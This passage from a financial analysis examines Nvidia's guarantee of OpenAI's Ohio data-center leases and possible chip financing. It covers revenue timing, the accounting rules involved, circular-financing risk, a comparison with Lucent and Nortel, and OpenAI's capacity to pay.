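The last two rows are the least certain because they depend on unbuilt power plants and on someone guaranteeing the second half of the leases. Without those two rows, the total would be about $186 billion.

### Why one site could bring several rounds of sales

The campus has a limited power supply, so once OpenAI has filled it, Nvidia can sell more equipment there only to replace what is already installed. If OpenAI bought new chips every four years, each building would go through five sets during its 20-year lease, and the first 4.25 gigawatts would bring Nvidia $750 billion to $1 trillion. If it bought them about every seven years, there would be three sets, worth $450 billion to $600 billion. For the whole campus at the Journal's price, Nvidia's sales would average $87.5 billion a year on a four-year cycle and $50 billion on a seven-year cycle.

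If OpenAI replaced its chips every four years, those installed in 2028 would be due for replacement in 2032, when the last new buildings would also be opening. Nvidia's Ohio sales that year could reach about $117 billion.

These later rounds are worth less to Nvidia today than their totals, because it would wait up to 16 years for the money. At a discount rate of 8 percent, five equal purchases made four years apart are worth about as much today as three made immediately. The price per gigawatt could also fall if competitors caught up, and OpenAI could keep older chips for less demanding work. The lease puts Nvidia in a good position to make later sales, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to any upgrades.

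### How much of the revenue would be extra?

Nvidia could sell some of these chips to other customers if OpenAI didn't buy them. According to Morningstar, Nvidia described its 70 percent growth forecast as limited by supply. During such a shortage, sending chips to Ohio leaves fewer for other buyers, so Nvidia's total sales hardly change.

Chips are in short supply, but Nvidia also warned in its August quarterly report that customers may postpone purchases because they lack data centers to put the equipment in or money to pay for it. The Ohio campus and the chip financing would ease both shortages. Nvidia may also need new buyers more by 2028 than it does now, if its suppliers have expanded enough by then.

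Nvidia's commitments to buy future supply rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing. If parts and manufacturing cost 28 cents per dollar of sales, $390 billion would support about $1.4 trillion in sales. This estimate is rough because the commitments include factory capacity and Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them. The size of the commitments may explain why Nvidia is willing to help customers pay.

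By July, Nvidia had committed to buying $279 billion of supply, but only $12 billion of that was due after January 2029, so little of it was for the later Ohio chips. At that point, Nvidia could still wait to see how OpenAI's finances developed before ordering most of the parts for those chips. The summary of Nvidia's October figures doesn't show when its commitments are due.

### What Nvidia would risk by financing its own sale

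Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product. Nvidia's was 74.8 percent in the October quarter, and at that margin $350 billion of chips would cost it about $88 billion to make. Nvidia expects 71 to 72 percent in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer, which would raise the cost to between $98 billion and $102 billion. Morningstar attributes the fall to a sharp rise in memory prices and reported a forecast of 72.5 percent for fiscal 2028, which would put the cost at about $96 billion. These are company-wide averages, and nobody knows the margin on chips Nvidia will sell in 2030.

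If Nvidia delivered $350 billion of chips on credit and was never paid, it would lose the roughly $100 billion it had spent on them, and the rest would be profit it never collected. A bank that lent $350 billion for the chips and got nothing back would lose the full amount.

The table compares a loan from Nvidia with one from outside lenders that Nvidia guarantees in full, using a hypothetical $10 billion batch of chips that costs Nvidia $2.8 billion to make. OpenAI agrees to pay for the batch in five equal annual installments at 8 percent interest but stops after two. The example makes the harsh assumption that the chips are worthless by then.

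| | Nvidia lends the money | Nvidia guarantees an outside loan |
|---|---|---|
| Cash Nvidia receives for the chips | $5.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Nvidia's payment under the guarantee | None | $6.5 billion |
| Cost of making the chips | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Left over before tax and other costs | $2.2 billion | $0.7 billion |

Nvidia comes out ahead in both cases, even though its customer has defaulted and the chips have no resale value. It keeps less with the guarantee because the outside lenders have collected about $1.5 billion of interest. In exchange, it gets the full price on delivery.

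Measuring Nvidia's loss by production cost makes vendor financing look safer than it is while chips are scarce. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same batch, Nvidia gave up $10 billion by selling it to OpenAI on credit. If nobody else wanted the chips, the $2.8 billion production cost is closer to the true loss.

Tax would also increase the cash at stake. Nvidia expects to pay 16 to 18 percent of its profit in tax this year, and US rules generally don't let a company that regularly sells goods on installments postpone the tax until the customer pays. At a 72 percent gross margin and a 17 percent tax rate, the tax on $350 billion of sales would be roughly $43 billion. Nvidia might have to pay that tax before it could deduct any bad debts.

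If OpenAI defaulted, the loss in Nvidia's accounts could be much larger than the cash Nvidia had spent, because it would have to write off money it had already counted as revenue. If Nvidia were the only lender in the staged purchase and charged 8 percent interest, OpenAI would owe it about $221 billion at the peak. Nvidia's shareholders' equity, its assets minus its debts, was $229 billion at the end of July. That equity will probably be much larger by the early 2030s, and the chips would be worth something, but a default on that scale would be very damaging.

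Credit sales have already affected Nvidia's cash flow on a smaller scale. In the quarter to July 26, revenue rose 18 percent, but cash from operations fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion and the amount customers owed rose $22.3 billion (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the slower collection to longer payment terms for certain investment-grade customers on large agreements. OpenAI would be a weaker borrower than those customers, and its peak debt in the Ohio example would be about three and a half times what all of Nvidia's customers owed the company in July.

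### When Nvidia could record a credit sale as revenue

Under Topic 606, the Financial Accounting Standards Board's main revenue standard for US companies, a seller normally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, even if the customer pays later. If Nvidia sold $35 billion of chips in 2028 on five-year credit, it could therefore report the revenue that year.

It could do so only if it was probable that it would collect substantially all of the money it was entitled to. In US accounting, "probable" means likely, which is a stricter test than a better-than-even chance. Nvidia would have to consider whether OpenAI was able and willing to pay on time, and it could not count its right to repossess the chips as limiting the credit risk.

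If OpenAI failed this test, Nvidia would deliver the chips without recording a sale. It would generally treat OpenAI's payments as a liability until it had received nearly all the money and did not have to refund it, or until OpenAI's finances improved enough to pass. Lacking an investment-grade rating would not by itself make OpenAI fail, because plenty of companies without one pay their bills. Selling in stages would help, since Nvidia could reassess OpenAI's finances before agreeing to each new batch.

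Nvidia might also expect from the start to accept less than the stated price. If it charged $10 billion but expected to settle for $8 billion, it would treat the difference as a discount and record about $8 billion of revenue.

A customer that passes the test could still default. Under a separate standard on credit losses, Nvidia would estimate its expected losses over the life of the debt and record them as an expense at the outset. If a customer owed $10 billion and had a 10 percent chance of default, and Nvidia would lose 60 percent of the debt in a default, the expense would be about $600 million and revenue would stay at $10 billion.

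### How Nvidia would separate interest from the price

A customer that pays over five years is buying chips and borrowing money. Topic 606 requires the seller to separate the two if the financing is significant. The seller then records the price of the chips as revenue on delivery and the interest as income over the life of the loan.

This prevents a seller from raising its revenue by offering "free" credit. If OpenAI paid $2 billion a year for five years, with no stated interest, Nvidia could not record $10 billion of revenue. It would have to discount the payments at a rate that reflected OpenAI's credit. If that rate were 8 percent, Nvidia would record about $8 billion of revenue on delivery and $2 billion of interest later. Using the 4.6 percent that Nvidia pays on its own five-year bonds would overstate revenue, at nearly $8.8 billion.

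A seller may skip this calculation if it expects the customer to pay within a year of delivery. Nvidia's normal payment terms qualify because they are a year at most, but a five-year deal for the Ohio chips would not.

### Leases and promises to buy back chips

If Nvidia leased the chips to OpenAI, the timing of its revenue would depend on how much of the chips' value OpenAI used up. Under the leasing standard, Topic 842, a lease counts as a sale for accounting purposes if it covers most of the asset's remaining useful life, commonly 75 percent or more, and the lessor will probably collect the rent. A lease can also qualify if the present value of the rent covers substantially all of the asset's price, usually 90 percent or more.

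A five-year lease on chips that last six years covers 83 percent of their life, so Nvidia would record most of the revenue at the start. If the chips lasted eight years, the lease would cover only 63 percent of their life and fail that test. The rent might then fail the other test too. In the earlier example with a 20 percent resale value, the rent is worth about 86 percent of the price.

For a $10 billion batch on those terms, Nvidia would record about $8.6 billion of revenue at the start if the lease counted as a sale. Otherwise, it would keep the chips on its books and record about $2.2 billion of rent a year. Arguing that its chips last a long time reassures lenders but makes it harder for Nvidia to record a lease as a sale.

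A promise to buy chips back can also delay revenue. If Nvidia sold a batch for $10 billion and agreed to repurchase it for $3 billion after four years, OpenAI would not have full control of the chips, so Nvidia would have to account for the deal as a lease. If the repurchase price were $10 billion or more, the deal would count as a loan to Nvidia, secured by the chips, and Nvidia would record no sale. When the customer can choose whether to sell the chips back, the accounting depends largely on whether the repurchase price gives it a strong reason to do so.

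If Nvidia instead promises to support the chips' resale value, the buyer keeps the chips and can sell them to anyone. Nvidia could then generally record the sale on delivery and account for its promise separately as a guarantee. This suits Nvidia better than a buy-back promise if it wants to report revenue early. Nvidia may choose to give this kind of support to projects funded through the financing platforms it announced in August, but only for a portion of specific projects.

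Nvidia already has a related arrangement with some AI cloud companies, which buy its equipment while it promises to rent computing capacity from them, typically for six years. These promises totaled $36 billion at the end of July, and they shrink as other customers use the capacity. Nvidia records revenue on the initial equipment sale. Under Topic 606, the U.S. accounting standard for revenue, if Nvidia paid a customer more than the customer's service was worth, it would have to deduct the excess from its revenue. The same would apply if it overpaid for OpenAI's shares in connection with a chip sale.

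### How a guarantee would appear in the accounts

If outside lenders paid for the chips, Nvidia would receive cash on delivery and could normally record the sale then, even if it had guaranteed the loan. It would have to estimate the guarantee's value, record that amount as a liability and deduct it from the revenue on the chips. If it sold $10 billion of chips and valued its guarantee at $400 million, it would record $9.6 billion of revenue.

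A guarantee's value is usually much lower than the most the guarantor could pay, because the customer will probably not default. Nvidia's lease guarantees for AI cloud companies could cost it up to $3.5 billion, but it described their fair value as "not significant". It classifies them as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another party's credit, and records changes in their value outside its operating profit. A large guarantee on chip loans could likewise add little to Nvidia's reported debts, so investors would need to find the maximum exposure in the notes to its financial statements.

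Nvidia disclosed the $105 billion lease guarantee in the notes to the August report, but it signed the guarantee after the quarter had ended and did not explain how it would value the commitment. The report for the October quarter is the first to cover the period in which Nvidia signed. Nvidia missed the deadline for that report because of weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the company said it had found no resulting errors in its published accounts.

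## Is this circular financing, and who bears the risk?

Nvidia's lease guarantee is not circular in the strict sense, because Nvidia pays nothing unless OpenAI defaults. A loan from Nvidia for the Ohio chips would be circular, since the money would come back to Nvidia as sales revenue. Critics also worry more broadly that supporting customers, whether through guarantees or loans, would cost Nvidia the most when those customers were failing and its own sales were falling.

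### The case against Nvidia's deals

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, is short Nvidia, so he profits if its shares fall. Constantin reported that his comment on the July talks was "around and around we go." In circular financing, a customer uses Nvidia's money or credit to buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the sale. Higher sales lift Nvidia's share price and make it easier for Nvidia to support the next customer.

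In *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower than reported*, Hong (2026) connects the deal to fears of artificial demand. Suppose a chipmaker's sales rise from $80 billion to $100 billion, and the extra $20 billion comes from customers who could not have paid without its help. Investors see 25 percent growth, but the amount customers can buy on their own credit hasn't grown. If the chipmaker stopped helping, its sales could drop back quickly.

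This is worse because Nvidia could have to pay just when its own business is weakest, which bankers call **wrong-way risk**. As Axios put it, everything is fine until one company has a problem, and then both do. An insurer that guaranteed OpenAI's rent could lose money on the guarantee without harm to the rest of its business. But if OpenAI failed because demand for AI was weak, Nvidia would owe money under the guarantee, lose a major customer and probably see other customers cut their orders too.

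Nvidia's shareholdings add to this risk. According to its August quarterly report, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 26, more than half of the $74.4 billion its operations brought in. It held about $94 billion of shares at the end of July, and gains on shares made up about 17 percent of its pretax profit for the half-year. Some of these companies are not customers, but Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and several cloud companies that use its chips. Nvidia's profit rises when their valuations rise, and a slump in AI would reverse those gains.

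Danni Hewson, head of financial analysis at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Rooprai and Bautzer that investors were right to worry, but that some circular financing was inevitable in an industry with so few large companies. Hewson thinks the biggest test is whether the investments earn a decent return. That seems the right standard. If people and businesses pay OpenAI enough to cover its rent and chips, it matters little that Nvidia's credit helped it get started.

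### How investors reacted

Nvidia's shares fell by 4.5 to 5 percent on July 27, the first trading day after the Journal's article. The company was worth around $5 trillion, so a 4.5 percent fall reduced its value by about $225 billion, nearly as much as the guarantee then under discussion.

Expected losses on the guarantee can't easily explain a fall that large. If OpenAI had a 30 percent chance of defaulting, and a default would cost Nvidia half of the $250 billion, the expected loss would be $37.5 billion. Investors may have been more worried about the chip financing, or may have concluded that OpenAI could not afford so many chips without help. Some of the fall may also have been unrelated to Ohio.

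The debt market reacted as well. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that the price of credit default swaps on Nvidia's bonds had its largest rise within a day since active trading in them began the previous November. These contracts work like insurance against a borrower's default, and their price rises when investors see more risk. The reaction suggests that lenders saw the proposed guarantee as a real addition to Nvidia's obligations, but it doesn't mean investors expected Nvidia to default. The company had about $33 billion of debt at the end of July and considerably more than that in cash and marketable debt securities.

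Nvidia's sales growth soon outweighed the concern. Its shares fell for seven trading days through August 24, a period that included the signing of the smaller guarantee, then rose 4.4 percent in late trading on August 26 after it reported results, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026).

### Does Nvidia's reply hold up?

Huang denied in August that the Ohio deal was circular financing. Nvidia's post about the deal contains three arguments that support the denial.

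OpenAI will pay rent to SB Energy, which will repay its lenders, and Nvidia will pay under its guarantee only after a default. This is the most direct argument that the financing isn't circular. But Nvidia has also put $30 billion into OpenAI, enough to rent the whole finished campus for about a year and a half. Because money is interchangeable, nobody can say whether any of that $30 billion will go to rent. The guarantee also helps Nvidia sell chips even if Nvidia never has to pay, because it makes the campus easier to finance and keeps most rival chips out.

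Nvidia also compares securing sites to securing its supply of chips and memory. In both cases, it commits money early because it expects demand later. The comparison is partly right, since Nvidia can't sell chips to customers who have nowhere to run them. However, Nvidia can use the memory it orders in a system for any customer, while a payment under the guarantee covers a loss on a building that someone else owns. The guarantee also lasts 20 years per building, whereas nearly all of the supply commitments Nvidia reported in August fall due by early 2029.

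The comparison also supports the critics in one respect, because the two kinds of "supply" are not independent risks. If demand for AI fell sharply, Nvidia could have too many parts on order and have to pay for empty buildings at the same time.

Nvidia also argues that most of its customers pay for their own sites. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, bought $48.7 billion of its data center products in the quarter to July 26, or 55 percent of the total. In the next quarter, they bought $60.1 billion out of $107.6 billion, or 56 percent (Tunguz, 2026, *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*). Most of the other customers presumably arrange their own sites too, because this group includes industrial companies and other large businesses.

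Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...*, presented this wider customer base as a strong rebuttal to claims that AI is a bubble. The wider base makes Nvidia less dependent on spending by a few giant companies, but it also includes the customers most likely to need Nvidia's credit, namely AI labs and neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI computing). Nvidia describes the leading labs as "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support".

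The labs' share of Nvidia's business is also rising. Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, estimated that the labs would account for about 15 percent of data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). In August, Kress expected demand from the labs to make up about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year, according to Fortune (2026). A quarter of Nvidia's current forecast for fiscal 2028 would be about $185 billion.

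Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers also depend partly on the labs. When Microsoft or Oracle buys chips to serve OpenAI, it pays Nvidia but counts on OpenAI to pay its cloud bills. Most of Nvidia's direct customers fund their own purchases, but the hyperscaler figures understate how much of its sales depends on the labs' finances.

### Would the same reply work for the chips?

OpenAI's rent payments don't resolve the concern that the chip financing is circular. If Nvidia lent OpenAI $10 billion for chips, OpenAI would send the money back to Nvidia to buy them. Nvidia would have no more cash than before the loan, but it could record a sale as long as it expected OpenAI to repay. It would receive new money only as OpenAI repaid the loan over the following years.

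If a bank lent the $10 billion and Nvidia guaranteed all of it, Nvidia would get cash from outside the loop, but the risk would be almost the same. The bank could approve the loan because it trusted Nvidia, even if it had no confidence in OpenAI.

The share of the risk that independent lenders keep is a more useful measure than the route the cash takes. Lenders who could lose most of their money have good reason to check whether OpenAI can repay it. They would still need to do so if Nvidia supported up to 25 percent of the chips' value, as it may on some of its new financing platforms. But if Nvidia covered the whole loan, their willingness to lend would be little evidence of demand for OpenAI's services.

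In August, a month after the reports of the chip talks, Kress told investors, "We're not making loans." She was explaining Nvidia's deals with neoclouds, so the remark does not rule out a loan to OpenAI. In those deals, Nvidia promises to rent capacity from a neocloud, which reassures the neocloud's banks, and in return gets a share of the rental revenue above a minimum level. Kress described this as getting paid twice, once for the hardware and again from the rent.

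Kress also said that independent investors judge every deal "on its own merits". But one of the merits they consider is Nvidia's promise to pay for capacity that nobody else rents, so the statement doesn't show whether the neocloud would have secured the loan without that promise.

### The comparison with Lucent and Nortel

The usual cautionary example for this kind of financing is the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Lucent and Nortel, two of the largest makers of telephone and internet equipment, helped young network companies borrow money to buy their products. By 2000, Lucent had promised customers roughly $8 billion in loans and guarantees, about a quarter of its annual sales and several times its profit that year. Nortel had extended about $3 billion, or a tenth of its sales.

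When investors stopped funding the new networks, many of Lucent's and Nortel's customers went bankrupt. Lucent set aside more than $2 billion for bad customer debts in fiscal 2001. Lost sales did far more damage. Nortel's revenue fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to less than $11 billion in 2002. Lucent's fell from about $34 billion to $12 billion in two years, although part of that drop came from spinning off two businesses.

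Another danger is that a supplier that also controls its customer's credit can push the customer into buying too much. In 1998, Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, a company that was building wireless networks. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, and a court later found that Lucent had pressed it to buy equipment it did not need so that Lucent could report higher sales. The court ordered Lucent to return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before the bankruptcy. There is no evidence of such pressure in Ohio, but exclusivity and chip financing together would give Nvidia similar leverage.

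Nvidia's commitments are larger relative to sales than Lucent's were. Its $118 billion of guarantees in October equaled about a third of its revenue over the previous 12 months. If it also lent OpenAI the full price of the Ohio chips, the loan would peak at about $221 billion in the staged example.

However, Nvidia is much better able to absorb losses than Lucent was. It earned about $183 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, which is more than its guarantees would cost even if it had to pay the maximum on every one. Lucent's operations were using up cash by 2001, while Nvidia's brought in $74.4 billion in six months. Nvidia's high profit margins would also reduce its loss on any chips that OpenAI never paid for.

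Supply also differs from the telecom boom, when companies installed far more fiber-optic cable than their customers needed and much of it sat unused for years. AI chips are scarce in 2026, and customers use them as soon as they arrive. But the first Ohio chips won't arrive until 2028, and a shortage can end quickly if suppliers expand while customers cut back. If a glut developed, it would probably clear faster than the fiber glut because chips become outdated within a few years. That would help Nvidia's later sales but not a lender holding the old chips.

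Nvidia's risk is also more concentrated. Lucent and Nortel lent to many companies, though most of those borrowers failed for similar reasons. OpenAI's leases account for $105 billion of Nvidia's $118 billion in guarantees, so whether Nvidia loses money on them depends largely on OpenAI's finances.

The telecom collapse suggests that investors should pay as much attention to Nvidia's sales as to its guarantees. If its revenue reached about $741 billion in fiscal 2028, as its latest forecast implies, and then fell by a third, it would lose about $178 billion of gross profit a year until sales recovered. A single year's loss would be more than the maximum it could pay under all its current guarantees.

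### Can OpenAI afford the campus?

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and used about $8 billion more cash than it brought in. It has grown quickly since then, but the Ohio campus requires spending on a far larger scale.

The table estimates what OpenAI would owe each year at three stages of construction. It makes the rough assumptions that OpenAI pays its promised rent in equal amounts over 20 years and pays for the chips, at the Journal's price, over five years at 8 percent interest.

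| Capacity in use | Rent per year | Chip payments per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.8 IT gigawatts | $2 billion | $9 billion | $11 billion |
| First 4.25 IT gigawatts | $10 billion | $47 billion | $57 billion |
| All 8 IT gigawatts | $20 billion | $88 billion | $108 billion |

The first stage would use up most of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so paying for even that would require substantial growth. If OpenAI could spend half its revenue on Ohio, it would need about $216 billion in annual revenue to pay for the full campus, roughly 17 times its 2025 total. The $110 billion funding round it announced in February would cover the full campus for about one year.

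The Ohio campus is also only part of OpenAI's plans. Including the AMD and Broadcom chips, its existing and planned commitments could reach about 32 gigawatts, four times the capacity in Ohio. OpenAI may not build all of it, and some sites will earn revenue before others open, but it cannot use the same revenue to pay for every site.

According to Hong, Nvidia's investor materials said OpenAI would need to reinvest future revenue to fund its expansion. That can work if each new group of buildings brings in enough revenue to help pay for the next. But a slowdown could leave OpenAI owing rent on buildings it ordered when its forecasts were higher.

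OpenAI could reduce some of these costs by buying fewer chips, keeping old ones longer or delaying filling a building. The rent is much harder to reduce, but it makes up less than a fifth of the total. A moderate revenue shortfall would therefore probably hurt Nvidia's chip sales before it led to payments under the guarantee.

### Who would lose what

If OpenAI stopped paying for everything in Ohio, the losses would fall on several companies.

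| Who | What they could lose | What would limit the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to $105 billion under the guarantee, its investments in OpenAI and SB Energy, and any chip credit it had given | New tenants, a sale of the buildings, and anything it recovered from OpenAI |
| SB Energy and SoftBank | Future rent and the value of their investment in the campus | The guarantee, and SoftBank's limited promises to its subsidiary |
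| Lenders for the buildings | Loans that the rent no longer covered | The buildings, SB Energy's own capital and the guarantee |
| Lenders for the chips | The unpaid part of the chip loans | The chips, and any support from Nvidia |

Before any chip financing, Nvidia's direct exposure would be at most $138 billion, made up of the guarantee, its $30 billion investment in OpenAI and its $3 billion commitment to SB Energy. That is about twice the $65.3 billion Nvidia earned in the October quarter. In a less extreme case, SB Energy would recover 70 percent of the buildings' guaranteed value and Nvidia would pay $31.5 billion. If both investments also became worthless, the total would be $64.5 billion, slightly less than Nvidia's profit for that quarter.

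A loss of that size would hurt shareholders, but it would not threaten Nvidia's survival unless its sales also collapsed. Nvidia could free up cash by stopping share buybacks. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends in the October quarter, and it had board approval for another $227.3 billion of buybacks. But cash it spends on buybacks now won't be available to cover a default in 2032. In the first half of the fiscal year, it borrowed $24.9 billion while returning about $45 billion to shareholders.

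SB Energy is more exposed relative to its size. Nvidia has backed only nine of OpenAI's 17 leases, so SB Energy should be reluctant to build for the other eight without another guarantor. Even on the nine backed leases, the guarantee covers defined costs, not 20 years of expected profit. If the rent and the guarantee payments fell short, SB Energy's shareholders would lose money before its lenders did. SoftBank would probably lose money on both SB Energy and its large stake in OpenAI.

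Lenders for the buildings have the best protection, especially on the first half of the campus. They rely on Nvidia's ability to pay, and the same circumstances that would ruin OpenAI could weaken Nvidia too. But Nvidia would have to decline enormously to be unable to cover a guarantee of this size.

Lenders financing the chips would be in a weaker position. Without support from Nvidia, they could lose much of the unpaid loan if the borrower defaulted in a weak market. The more support Nvidia gave, the more of that risk it would take back.

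The planned owners of the gas plants, including a US government department and a Japanese state bank, could also lose their main customer. They could sell the electricity to others through the grid, but perhaps at a lower price.

### Nvidia's commitments in November

EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees as of October 25, though they could cost it up to $118 billion. The Ohio guarantees don't begin to take effect until 2028, so the lack of payments so far is not evidence that they are safe.

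Nvidia's guarantees now cover some hardware financing as well as buildings. In August, Nvidia listed only guarantees for land, power and building shells. Guarantees other than the Ohio one rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. They are small next to $350 billion, but they show that Nvidia is willing to support equipment purchases with its credit.

Nvidia also had $102 billion of data center lease and cloud commitments, up from $56 billion in August. Its commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion over the same period, so leases apparently account for most of the increase. The leases are firmer obligations than the guarantees because Nvidia is the tenant and owes the rent unless it can pass the lease on.

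*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That matches the sum of $390 billion for supplies, $118 billion of guarantees and $32 billion for neoclouds, so it probably leaves out the leases. Nearly three-quarters of the total is for parts and manufacturing capacity, so the $540 billion is not all credit to customers, but much of it depends on the same demand.

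### Nvidia's policy after Huang

Huang resigned on November 12. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board chair, Harvey Jones, told investors the resignation followed the disclosure of personal behavior that broke company standards. The board did not give Nvidia's financing deals as a reason, and Jones said it did not intend to bring Huang back.

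On November 17, Kress told analysts that Nvidia was "taking a very strong look" at which companies it wanted to help with financing. Technopolis News reported that Kress presented this as a clarification of existing policy. The outlet also cited reports that Kress had resisted some of Huang's more ambitious deals and had cut the Ohio guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion. That would fit the smaller deal Nvidia signed, but the account is secondhand and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

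Technopolis also applied Kress's conditions for support to the Ohio guarantee. *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'* (박, 2026), an account of the same call on the Korean news site iNews24, applies them to neoclouds instead. In that account, a neocloud must secure equipment funding and get its data center running before Nvidia's commitment takes effect, and Nvidia can reduce or cancel some commitments. This makes it less likely that the Ohio guarantee depends on OpenAI's chip orders.

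Nvidia's neocloud commitments fell by 11 percent in the October quarter, but its guarantees rose by 9 percent, so it is not simply withdrawing its support. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 to 75 percent, and that its shares rose more than 4 percent in late trading. To grow that fast, Nvidia still needs customers who can pay.

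Tunguz argues that stricter financing could make Nvidia more dependent on hyperscalers, which are developing their own chips to replace Nvidia's. Other customers' share of Nvidia's data center sales fell from 45.3 percent in the July quarter to 44.1 percent in the October quarter. Tunguz links this decline to tighter terms, but one small decline is weak evidence. Kerravala reported that hyperscalers had put Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into service unusually quickly, which could also explain why their purchases grew faster than other customers'.

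Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to keep supporting OpenAI, even under a more cautious chief executive. Lending it $350 billion would be hard to reconcile with what Kress said in November. Supporting part of an outside loan for the first batch of chips would fit that policy much better, if OpenAI could show where the rest of the money would come from.
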